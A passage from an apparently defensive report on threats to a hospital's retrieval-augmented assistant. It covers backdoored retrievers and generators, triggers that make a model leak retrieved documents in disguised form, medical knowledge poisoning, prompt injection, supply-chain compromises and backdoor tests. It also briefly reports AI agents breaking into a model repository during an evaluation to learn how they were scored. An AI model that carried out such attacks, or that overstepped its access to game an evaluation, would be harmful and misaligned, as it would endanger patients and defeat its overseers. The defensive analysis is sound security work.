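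A simpler signal, based on near-duplicates with small differences, reached 0.998 in an exploratory test but failed when the attacker rewrote the whole passage. Patil's comparison of extracted numbers is more promising for doses, within the limits already described. If nothing else in the store can confirm a notice, a pharmacist would have to check the dose against an outside source, such as the manufacturer's letter.

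### Logs and traceback

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording who added each document, when, and under what authority. An ordinary log can do this, but an administrator can also edit an ordinary log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by including in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

`h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)`

Changing an old entry in VERA's log changes every hash after it. VERA also publishes signed checkpoints, each with the number of entries, a hash of the history and the hash of the previous checkpoint. In the prototype, these checkpoints exposed attempts to roll back the log or replace it with another. The log contains only recorded events, so an edit made directly in the database may not appear in it. Comparing the live documents with their last recorded hashes would reveal such an edit.

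If a clinician reports a wrong dose, traceback is the search for the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which retrieves the passages for the affected question and identifies the poisoned ones. It repeats the search until no poisoned passages remain among the top results, because removing one can let another move up into its place.

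*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to a few words. During normal use, the system saves the question, the ranked passages, the complete prompt and the answer. After a complaint, it hides one passage at a time and reruns the generator to find which omission most weakens the wrong answer. It then does the same with sentences and phrases, and finally halves the chosen phrase until only a short piece of text is left. It runs at most three rounds, each testing up to five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases, with up to six halvings. An operator can therefore use it with a generator that an outside company hosts.

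Traceback identifies words in a document, but the hospital still needs the version history to find out who wrote them. Traceback also can't find a missing document. If an insider deleted or relabelled the recall notice, it was never in the prompt, and hiding the other passages one by one won't reveal it. An investigator would have to run the question against an earlier copy of the knowledge base. The hospital's saved prompts contain patients' notes, so they need tight access rules and a deletion date.

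### Collusion and the administrator of the logs

Two colluding pharmacists can satisfy a rule that requires approval from two pharmacists, and a team of six contains 15 possible pairs. Requiring the approver to come from another department makes collusion harder to arrange, but an approver from outside the pharmacy may be less able to recognise a wrong dose. Someone who steals two passwords can also satisfy the rule, without anyone else's cooperation.

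Patil's number check has a similar weakness, since it works only if fewer than half of the sources for a figure are compromised. With three sources, it can tolerate one compromised source, provided that a different person or company controls each. If one administrator can write to all three, they amount to a single source.

The chain of hashes doesn't stop an administrator who holds the whole log and its signing key, because they can alter an entry and recalculate everything after it so that the forged log is consistent. Only someone with an earlier checkpoint can show that the log has changed, so the hospital should send checkpoints to someone the administrator can't overrule, such as its outside auditors. If they receive one every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected. Cui and Liu's traceback can't be relied on here either. Their threat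 model excludes tampering with the infrastructure, and the administrator could change the saved prompts before anyone replays them.

An insider who can create accounts or reset passwords can get around two-person approval without an accomplice by logging in as the second approver. Creating accounts, resetting passwords and changing the approval rules should also require two people. If a small hospital has only one person able to do all of this, its threat model should list that person's honesty as an assumption, alongside the integrity of the log.

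## Compromised models, datasets and tools

The hospital knows its administrators and can decide how far to trust them, but it has never met the people who trained its embedding model, and nobody on its staff can tell from the model's weights how it will behave. If a supplied part was altered before it arrived, the hospital's permissions and logs won't show the change. For each part, a defender therefore needs to know what an attacker could alter, when the effect would appear and how to detect it.

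### A retriever that returns the wrong passages

Anyone who alters the embedding model can change which passages reach the prompt without editing any documents. *DisarmRAG* uses this method to defeat generators that check the passages they receive. It found that earlier attacks with planted text succeeded 82.3% of the time on average in the usual research settings, but 22.3% of the time when common system prompts told the generator to check the passages or use its own knowledge.

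An attacker could try to plant a passage telling the generator not to check. But such a passage doesn't resemble a question about a drug dose, so a sound retriever would rarely return it. Tampering with the retriever removes this obstacle. Let R' be the tampered retriever, q\* the target question and i the planted instruction. The attacker wants:

`i ∈ R'(q*, D)`

`R'(q, D) ≈ R(q, D) for other questions q`

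The first line puts the instruction among the passages retrieved for the target question. The second keeps every other search almost normal, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong. The attacker also plants passages containing the false answer, and these filled most of the remaining top-5 places.

The experiments used 100 questions from each of the three collections used in the planted-document studies. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with a sceptical system prompt. The older attacks are *PoisonedRAG* and GASLITE, which plant text but do not modify the retriever.

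| Generator | Best older attack (%) | DisarmRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 94 |
| Qwen-Max | 32 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22 | 91 |

An attack counted as successful only if the response gave the false answer without the correct one, which is a stricter test than the one used for DenialRAG. But the researchers edited the retriever separately for each question, so these rates come from a hundred retrievers with one target each. When a single retriever had 25 targets, the rate was 78–83%.

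The edits did little harm to ordinary search. On Natural Questions, the largest loss from a single edit was 1.13 percentage points, in the share of relevant passages that appear among the first hundred results. With 25 targets, the losses reached about 5 points on one measure. Another embedding model, GTE, lost 2 to 4 points after a single edit. A benchmark could detect a loss of that size, but a buyer expects a model adapted to a new language or profession to score a little differently from the original.

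The attack is demanding because the attacker must get the hospital to adopt the altered model, plant text in the hospital's store and predict the question. The editing method also makes the retriever less likely to return the instruction for similar questions, so the attacker probably has to predict the wording fairly closely. Predicting the wording is easy with a fixed list of trivia questions but harder with questions asked on a ward. A supplier who only wanted to hide a recall notice might not need planted text if they could move the notice's embedding away from questions about the drug, but *DisarmRAG* doesn't measure this.

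The best chance of detecting the attack is to find the planted instruction, because it has to sit in the knowledge base. A scan for passages that address a model instead of a reader might find it, whichever retriever is in use. The hospital could also have a pharmacist read the five passages returned for each of the most common questions in its logs. Defences that act after retrieval are less promising. The attack still succeeded on 87% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset against Self-RAG, in which the generator assesses the passages it receives.

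The hospital could plausibly end up with an altered model, since it got its model from a repository account that had adapted a laboratory's original. *DisarmRAG* counts more than 355 adapted versions of one popular embedding model, bge-m3, and a Korean version alone has over 85,000 downloads. These figures show that many people rely on adapted copies, but they are not evidence that any copy is malicious. An attacker who controls such an account can also upload new versions with new targets. Pinning, which means staying on one exact version, limits the attacker to the targets they chose before the hospital downloaded the model.

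### A generator that leaks what it reads

*RAGLeak* tampers with the generator instead. The attacker supplies a model, or an adapter (a small file of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour), and later questions the finished system as an ordinary user. They need no access to the retriever or the documents. Writing G' for the tampered generator and Enc for a reversible way of disguising text:

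`G'(q, D_q) ≈ G(q, D_q)`

`G'(q + trigger, D_q) ≈ Enc(D_q)`

The model answers normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it outputs the retrieved passages in disguised form. The attacker then uses another language model to restore them.

The main tests used three models with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. The researchers trained each on 10,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, and tested it on 2,000 others. They counted a leak as successful if its score on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, exceeded 0.5.

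| Documents | Tampered models (%) | Untampered models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | 91–100 | 0–1 |
| Company emails | 58–73 | 0 |
| Computer code | 86–88 | 40–44 |

The last column matters for the code results because untampered models often reuse retrieved code in their answers, which the measure counts as a leak. The backdoor therefore adds less leakage on code than 86–88% suggests. On the medical dialogues, nearly all the leakage comes from the backdoor.

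*RAGLeak* also compares the disguise with cruder attacks. The next table gives success rates for the Qwen model on medical dialogues, first with no defence, then with a filter that compares answers with the stored documents, and finally with two published detectors.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Comparison filter (%) | SelfDefend (%) | CanaryRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an untampered model to reveal its passages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
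| Backdoor that copies passages word for word | 100 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Backdoor that paraphrases them | 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| RAGLeak | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |

The comparison filter stops all plain copying but misses disguised text, which shares too few words with the original. The filter from He and colleagues failed for the same reason. Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either, and its success rate on the medical dialogues stayed between 89% and 100%.

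These defences checked for recognisable text, though, and the disguised passages don't read like an answer to anything. A filter that rejects output that isn't ordinary language might catch them, at least until the attacker changed the disguise. *RAGLeak* tests only one disguise and no access controls. If the system searches only documents the user may read, the trigger can release only those documents.

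The danger to the hospital depends on which supplier is dishonest. The hosting company already sees every prompt, so it would learn nothing new from the backdoor. The model's developer doesn't see the prompts, so it would gain from the backdoor, but it would need a clinician's account to send the trigger.

Some backdoors stay inactive until the customer changes the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes research in which the trigger is quantisation, a common way to shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. Tests on the full-size model can therefore miss a backdoor that becomes active in the smaller version the customer deploys.

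### The files around the model

A downloaded model often comes with wrapper code, which assembles the prompt and formats the answer, and with text files of settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered only these files, not the models. They split the change between the wrapper and the settings, so that someone who inspects either file alone is less likely to notice their combined effect. The attack takes effect when the wrapper modifies the model's finished answer before it reaches the user.

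They tested 15 deployments. On the five in the main experiment, the added behaviour appeared in 91–100% of outputs with no defence and in 68–82% with one of four defences in place. These drops are hard to interpret because one of the defences signed the models but not the wrapper or settings. That shouldn't hinder this attack at all, yet the behaviour appeared in only 75–82% of outputs with it in place. Some of the drop must therefore have other causes, such as the way the software read the outputs.

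The alterations were deliberately harmless, such as a visible banner or a changed disclaimer. An attempt to reorder cited sources took effect in only 0.5% of outputs, because few of the test answers listed any sources. RAG assistants usually cite sources, so the rate could be higher for them. However, the hidden behaviour needs a secret key that Arif and colleagues keep out of the published files and supply when the wrapper runs. A real attacker would have to get that key into the victim's system.

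Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the attack when someone other than the publisher alters a release and re-uploads it, because the publisher's signature no longer matches. It does not help if the publisher is the attacker, because the altered bundle then carries a valid signature. The hospital's inventory records a hash for its embedding model, and that hash should cover every file that came with the model.

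### Datasets and document feeds

The hospital's 9,000 licensed documents are a supplied dataset that can change every night. If somebody falsifies a dose at the vendor, or at the drug-data publisher that supplies it, clinicians can receive the false dose after the next synchronisation. The hospital would have no trigger or strange login to detect. Signatures on individual documents wouldn't help if the vendor signed them after the change.

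Comparing each delivery with the previous one would probably reveal a falsified dose, but nobody at the hospital currently does this. Doses in established monographs seldom change, so software could list every altered number and an employee could check the list against the vendor's release notes. This check would miss a falsehood that was already in the first delivery. Finding that would require comparing the data with a source that doesn't buy from the same publisher.

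A feed can also change owners. Suppose the hospital indexed the web page of a medical society, which later merged with another and let its web address lapse. A stranger could register the address and publish new dosing advice there. The assistant would keep fetching the page, and the encrypted connection would look valid because the new owner can get a certificate for the address. This might happen years after the hospital approved the source. Checking who owns each address every year would help, as would pausing any feed whose content changes sharply.

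Poisoned fine-tuning data does no harm until somebody trains a model on it, and even then the effect may depend on a trigger. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets, because collecting and labelling enough data of their own costs too much. Medical training data carries the same risk of poisoning.

Reading a random sample can reveal heavy poisoning. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one is:

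`P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 40% of the training examples are poisoned, as in *RAGLeak*, a reviewer who samples 20 will almost certainly see one. At 1%, the chance falls to 18%, and the reviewer would have to read about 300 to reach 95%. This assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned example on sight, but a plausible false dose doesn't stand out the way disguised output does. In *RAGLeak*, the attacker trains the model, so the customer may never see the data.

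### Parsers, databases and connectors

Ordinary software handles the documents before and after the models do. The table covers four kinds that a RAG system often gets from outside.

| Part | What an attacker could alter | When the effect appears | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, which extracts text from PDFs and other files | The text of any document before indexing | At the next indexing run | Comparing stored passages with the original pages |
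| Vector database | Search results or stored text | On every search, or only on chosen ones | Running the same searches on a separate copy with different software |
| Orchestration library, which passes data between the components | Prompts and answers; it can also steal access keys | As soon as a program loads it, or even earlier | Unexpected network connections; differences between the package and its public source code |
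| Connector to an outside tool | The tool's results and its description; it can also copy the data it receives | On any call, perhaps long after approval | Questions with known answers; a record of every request and result |

A compromised parser would be especially difficult to deal with because the hospital's nightly index rebuild would reproduce the false text each time, even though the source documents and their hashes would be correct.

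Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools to a language model. The model chooses between tools by reading descriptions that the server supplies. Arif and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a carefully written description made an AI agent more likely to pick the attacker's tool. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can change its behaviour, and the customer can't detect the change by hashing a file. The hospital's drug-interaction tool has this problem whether or not it uses MCP. Testing it daily against known interactions would catch a general fault, but not a false result for one rare pair of drugs.

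Some weaknesses exist without any tampering. Smith and Ingram report that LangChain, a popular orchestration library, had a component for solving mathematical problems that could execute arbitrary code. This was a programming error, so a genuine, correctly signed copy of the library would also have contained it.

Attackers can also give a malicious package the same name as a genuine one. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install software. A genuine package with the same name existed on a separate index run by the developers of PyTorch, a framework for building AI models. Under some settings, the installation program gave PyPI priority, so developers who requested the genuine package received the malicious one. The malicious package collected user names, system settings and private files.

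### LiteLLM, compromised twice

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that it has more than 95 million downloads a month. In a RAG system, it can sit between the assembled prompt and the hosted generator, where it often has access to the operator's keys. Attackers compromised it in March 2026 and again in October, both times with malware that stole credentials.

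The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by another company, Aqua. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua replaced its credentials after an earlier breach but didn't cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua thinks the attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones, which let them attack Trivy again on 19 March.

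LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its release process. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed a token, and the malicious releases followed. Two of them appeared on PyPI on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an estimate of 46 minutes and a count of 46,996 downloads in that time. Automated systems may download a package many times, so the number of victims was probably lower. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although its headline states the exposure as fact.

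Reviewing the public source code wouldn't have revealed the malicious code, because the attackers had added it only to the packages on PyPI. One of the two versions ran its malware whenever any Python program started, even if that program never used LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware severely disrupted his computer, and less disruptive malware might have gone undetected for longer.

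The March attack didn't affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, because the image used pinned versions. But Willison reports that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them hadn't pinned it in a way that would have kept the malicious versions out. An organisation could therefore have installed the malware through one of those packages without choosing to use LiteLLM.

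LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring approval did not help because the attackers could give it themselves, as with the two stolen passwords at the hospital. LiteLLM's status post of 21 October (LiteLLM, 2026) describes compiled malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely.

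*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the company's findings, adds that the stolen token probably came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was reachable from the internet, though the company hadn't confirmed how the attackers first got in. Anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC without pinning a version could have received the malware, as could anyone who ran certain Docker images, including "latest", between 11:46 and 14:20. The "latest" label moves to each new release, so it doesn't give the protection that pinned versions gave Docker users in March.

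Neither attack is known to have changed an assistant's answers, but stolen credentials can let a thief do so. If the hospital kept the synchronisation account's password on the affected server, a thief could use it to rewrite 9,000 documents, and the changes would look like the account's normal work. Removing the bad package would not lock the thief out. The hospital would have to replace every secret the server could read and cancel the old ones at the same moment, the step Aqua missed.

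### A break-in at a model repository

Hugging Face hosts many of the models and datasets that RAG developers download. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the platform while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

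A break-in of this kind matters to a threat model because an intruder with enough access to a repository could replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it. Customers who checked the file against that hash would then find a match. The break-in isn't evidence that anyone altered a hosted model or dataset, and the motive METR describes wouldn't require doing so.

The hospital can check its own copy because it recorded the embedding model's hash when it downloaded the file. If that was before July and the installed file still matches, the break-in can't have affected that file. The match doesn't show whether the model was sound to begin with. A hospital that downloaded the model later would need a hash from someone who had an earlier copy, or from the developer through a different channel.

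### What each control proves

Security teams often list these controls together, as though each added a little more of the same assurance. They answer different questions.

| Control | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | This is the same file as the one on record | Whether the recorded file was sound |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's signing key, or control of its signing process, approved this file | Whether that person was honest or authorised |
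| Safe file format | Opening the model file runs no hidden program | What the weights make the model do |
| Bill of materials | These are the components the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete and each component is sound |
| Backdoor test | The test found no trigger of the kinds it looks for | Every other kind of trigger |
| Isolation | A compromised part can reach only certain data and machines | What it does with the data it needs for its work |

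Operators who had already pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version would have avoided both sets of malicious releases. However, pinning also delays security fixes until somebody updates the pin. An operator could instead wait a week before adopting each new release, since the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for less than three hours. This works only if other people examine new releases promptly, and urgent fixes need an exception.

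**Safe formats** protect against model files that run malicious code when opened. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. These used pickle, a Python file format that can run a program when someone opens the file, and researchers were still finding such models a year later. A safe option in the software may not be enough. Keras, an AI framework, added a "safe mode" but still opened older files with the vulnerable code, so an attacker could supply a file in the older format. Refusing unsafe formats altogether is simpler. Safe formats don't stop DisarmRAG or RAGLeak, which hide their changes in the model's weights.

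**A bill of materials** is most useful after a compromise is disclosed. An organisation with a full list of its software could have searched it for LiteLLM in March and found copies installed as dependencies of other packages. The list wouldn't have warned anyone beforehand, because the malicious versions had LiteLLM's real name and plausible version numbers.

**Isolation** limits what an attacker gains from stolen access. The LiteLLM malware had to send credentials to the attackers, so blocking outbound traffic to all but a few approved destinations would have made the theft harder. Keeping fewer secrets on the server would have reduced the loss. But isolation does nothing against a generator with the RAGLeak backdoor, which leaks documents through the answers it has to give, or against a retriever that returns the wrong passage.

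**Backdoor tests** are the only control in the table that examines a model's hidden behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme that studied such tests from 2020, from which two main methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has others to compare them with, but the oddities become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

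Trying triggers one at a time is impractical. If a trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000³, or 27 trillion, possible triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 850 years, and longer triggers would remain untested. Trigger inversion avoids most of that search, but Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models. They also found that a method developed for one kind of model, such as an image recognition model, often fails on another.

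A positive result is also ambiguous. Models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as relying on grass to identify cows. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them even though nobody planted them. The hospital would have good reason to reject such a model, but not to accuse its supplier of sabotage.

### A signed model with a backdoor

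A model can pass almost every check and still be compromised. In a hypothetical case, a supplier adapts a public embedding model to medical English. An attacker steals a developer's password and adds poisoned examples to the training data, and the supplier trains the model on them without noticing. The supplier then saves the model in a safe format, lists its components, records its hash and signs the release.

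The hospital then checks the download. The hash matches, the file contains no executable code, and the list names the original model and the training data. The model's general search scores are close to the original's. Finally, the hospital checks the signature:

`Verify(public key, file, signature) = true`

This result is correct, but it depends only on the key, the signature and the exact contents of the file, so it would be equally correct for a backdoored model and a clean one. The same thing happened with the October release of LiteLLM, when the company's own pipeline signed the malware.

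The signature would still have revealed any change an outsider made to the file after the supplier released it, and it shows whom the hospital can question. To learn more, the hospital would have to ask how the supplier made the model, including who could change the training data and whether a second person reviewed those changes. It could also download the laboratory's original model and adapt it in-house. It would then depend on the laboratory and on its own training data, but no longer on the supplier.

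If the hospital suspects the model, it should replace the model instead of trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance, and the RAGLeak backdoor survived retraining on clean data. Replacing an embedding model also means rebuilding the index, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. The nightly rebuild would do this once the hospital had chosen and tested a substitute.

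## A worked threat model for a hospital assistant

Researchers have attacked medical AI systems through the documents the systems retrieve, the questions users send them, and the data developers train them on. A high success rate for one type of attack is weak evidence about the others, so before the hospital uses a published figure in its threat model, it needs to know what the attacker in that study could change.

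### Attacks on retrieved medical content

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked systems that compare a new medical image with stored ones and retrieve the closest match and its written report. Without knowing which images doctors would submit, the attacker slightly altered 40 images so that each resembled a common type in the store, and rewrote the attached reports. The false entries made up less than 1% of each knowledge base.

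Because models often correct obvious medical errors, the false reports were ones a doctor might plausibly write, such as a report that described a finding as milder than it was. Across five models and five datasets of chest X-rays and tissue samples, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% on average, but the effect varied widely. The table shows two results for GPT-5, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The middle column gives a figure for each of two retrievers.

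| Task | No attack | Under attack | Only cases where a false entry was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays (IU-XRay) | 93.9 | 92.0 and 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Classifying tissue samples (MHIST) | 69.2 | 48.9 and 48.6 | 30.0 |

Three filters, which looked for unusual images, unusual text, and images that didn't match their text, made little difference to how often the system retrieved the false entries. The hospital's assistant retrieves only text, so the altered images are no threat to it, but plausibly worded false entries are, because a model is less likely to reject a dose limit that is 50% too high than an absurd one.

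In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) had a language model write misleading passages for medical exam questions, such as an extract from an outdated guideline or a reversed warning about who shouldn't take a drug. Other models then removed passages that were harmless or obviously wrong. The remaining passages reduced the accuracy of models that took them at face value from 85.7% to 33.3%, so at least 61% of the answers that had been right (52.4 / 85.7) became wrong.

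They also compared ways of handling retrieved text, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro answering the questions. The right-hand column comes from PubMedQA, a set of research questions that models often get wrong without the relevant literature.

| Method | Correct with a misleading passage (%) | Correct on PubMedQA with sound evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without retrieved text | 86.4 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.7 | 69.7 |
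| AstuteRAG | 91.1 | 54.8 |
| RobustRAG | 80.9 | 49.8 |
| InstructRAG | 91.1 | 72.2 |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1 | 70.5 |

AstuteRAG resists false evidence but makes poor use of good evidence. RobustRAG does badly on PubMedQA, probably because the test supplies one passage per question and its voting needs several. Med-TrustRouter, the researchers' own method, answers each question in five ways and keeps the model's unaided answer unless another looks reliably better. This takes about 5.8 model calls per question. The researchers conclude that no fixed method is safe everywhere, but InstructRAG beat their router in both columns of this table. InstructRAG fell behind when the false material was a chain of reasoning instead of a passage, which is a less pressing case for the hospital.

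These were multiple-choice questions with synthetic falsehoods, and the models could already answer most of them from training. The hospital's generator doesn't have that advantage with local notices.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tampered with patients' messages to a chatbot. They ran 12 scenarios three times on each of three small commercial models. A hidden instruction, sometimes backed by invented studies or guidelines, led to unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations. Without it, the models gave such advice in 4 of 108. When the patient asked for follow-up advice two turns later, the models still gave the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

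The researchers then tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five attempts at one scenario show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Newer models have since replaced all three.

None of these conversations involved a knowledge base. In the test of the larger models, the attacker was assumed to have malicious code in the user's browser that changed the message before it was sent. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a compromised ward computer that altered clinicians' questions while every document stayed intact. The hospital should therefore add ward computers to its map, but it can't use 102 out of 108 as the success rate of a hostile document.

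### Poisoned training data

Much of the concern about poisoned medical AI began with training data. In the best-known result, Alber and colleagues (2025) found that a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when false medical information made up 0.001% of its training tokens (recounted in Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*).

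Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) and concluded that 100–500 poisoned examples can compromise a healthcare model, however large its training set. The attacks typically succeeded at least 60% of the time. The experiments poisoned models during training, often on general benchmarks with no medical content, and none of the figures comes from an attack on a RAG knowledge base.

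Neither number makes sense for the hospital's 12,000 documents, because 0.001% of them is about an eighth of one document and 500 is as many as all the pharmacy notices. An attacker may need to alter only one notice. The training results do apply to the embedding model and the generator, which other organisations trained. A poisoned model would also be harder to fix than an altered notice, since a pharmacist can restore the old notice in minutes but nobody at the hospital can undo a model's training.

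### Four scenarios

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, describes several possible attackers. A patient might falsify information to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a waiting list for surgery. A clinician might want to justify unnecessary treatment, and criminals might want to disrupt a hospital or steal its records. According to the survey, clinicians can usually only query a medical AI system. That understates staff access at this hospital, where 46 staff can also edit the documents.

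The four scenarios below are invented. "Existing control" means what the hospital does today, and the last column is a judgement about the risk that remains with only that control.

| Scenario | Access | Path to the answer | Harm | Existing control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose limit is edited | A pharmacist's account, misused or stolen | Notice, index, top 5 | Overdoses of one drug, in any patient who takes it | The store keeps old versions | High: nobody routinely compares them |
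| The vendor feed is altered | An editor's account at the content vendor or the drug-data publisher | Nightly delivery, index, top 5 | Wrong advice on many drugs, at every hospital that buys the data | Release notes | High: nobody checks them against the files |
| The embedding model is tampered with | The repository account that published it | The retriever ranks the wrong passages | Clinicians don't see a recall | A hash recorded at download | Moderate: the attack is difficult, but the hash would match a model that was altered earlier |
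| A hostile note enters a patient record | A patient speaking to the AI scribe, a staff account, or a letter from another clinic | Patient notes, straight into the prompt | Wrong advice about one patient | A doctor signs the note; a log names the account | Moderate: few patients are affected, but little stops the note once it is in the record |

Suppose someone using a pharmacist's account raises a drug's daily limit for patients with weak kidneys from 20 mg to 30 mg. The figure looks ordinary, and the assistant cites a genuine notice. Two-person approval would probably stop the edit and lower the residual risk to moderate.

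To guard against an altered feed, the hospital needs to compare each delivery with the last, keep a copy of the previous delivery that it can restore quickly, and have a named contact at the vendor, because another customer may find an error first. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a compromised supplier of medical AI models reaches 50–200 institutions at once, a figure they present as a projection.

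A clinician can check a dose against the cited notice, but she has nothing to check if a tampered embedding model causes the answer to omit a recall. Pharmacists could write one question for each current notice, and software could test every night whether that notice appears in the top five search results. A tampered model might still pass if it handled the test question normally and failed on other wordings. A separate keyword search would be a better backup. If the assistant looked up each drug by name and displayed any recall beside the answer, the clinician would see the recall even when the embedding model missed it.

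**The hostile note.** Notes don't have to rank in the top 5, so anything in them reaches the generator whenever a clinician asks about that patient. The hostile content might be an instruction or a false statement about an allergy. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested such instructions in a program that writes medical reports, including Covid-19 diagnoses, about invented patients. The original design gave one AI agent all the data and tools. The redesign divided the work among several agents with limited access, assembled prompts on the server and screened incoming text. Kearns ran each attack once per design on each of five models.

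| What the attacker wanted | Where the instruction was | Trials per design | Original design: success (%) | Redesign: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A changed diagnosis | Retrieved X-ray records | 50 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| A changed diagnosis | Text fields in the patient's record | 30 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Leaked data, misuse of tools or a replaced report | Both | 120 | 21.7 | 2.5 |

The redesign was good at keeping the agents to their task. It did almost nothing against text in the patient's record that changed the diagnosis, because an agent has to read the record and draw a conclusion from it to write a report. There were few trials, but the hospital should assume that limiting its assistant's access won't prevent this attack. The hospital could display the sentence from the notes that an answer relies on, with its author and date, so that the clinician can ask the patient or the author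 about it.

The hospital can still limit the consequences of hostile notes. Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve any high-impact action, such as a change to a medication list. The hospital's assistant only answers questions, and it should not be allowed to take actions until the hospital's engineers can defend it against hostile notes.

### How many harmful answers

The edited dose limit is the easiest of the four to estimate. Here, a harmful use means a clinician acts on the false dose, whether or not it injures the patient.

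Suppose clinicians ask the assistant 800 questions a day and 0.5% of them, or 4, concern the altered dose. The retriever returns the false notice for 80% of those questions, the generator follows it in 60% of those cases, and the clinician misses the resulting error 20% of the time. These figures are invented.

`800 × 0.005 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.384 harmful uses a day`

That is about 12 in 30 days and 69 in 180 days. If the uses are independent, about two days in three would pass without one, so the hospital might see no obvious cluster of errors.

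Only the figure for how often the generator follows the notice is tied to any measurement. The exam results from Zhang, Zeng and Xin give 0.61 for models that took the passage at face value. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fall from 86.4% to 54.7% gives about 0.37. Those models received one passage instead of five, but had more background knowledge of the subject than the hospital's generator has of local notices, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

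In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others keep their original values. The low and high values are also invented.

| Input | Original value | Low and high values | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on the topic | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1% | 5 to 23 |
| Retrieved | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 9 to 14 |
| Followed | 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.9 | 7 to 17 |
| Missed by the clinician | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 3 to 29 |
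| Days before detection | 30 | 1 to 180 | 0.4 to 69 |

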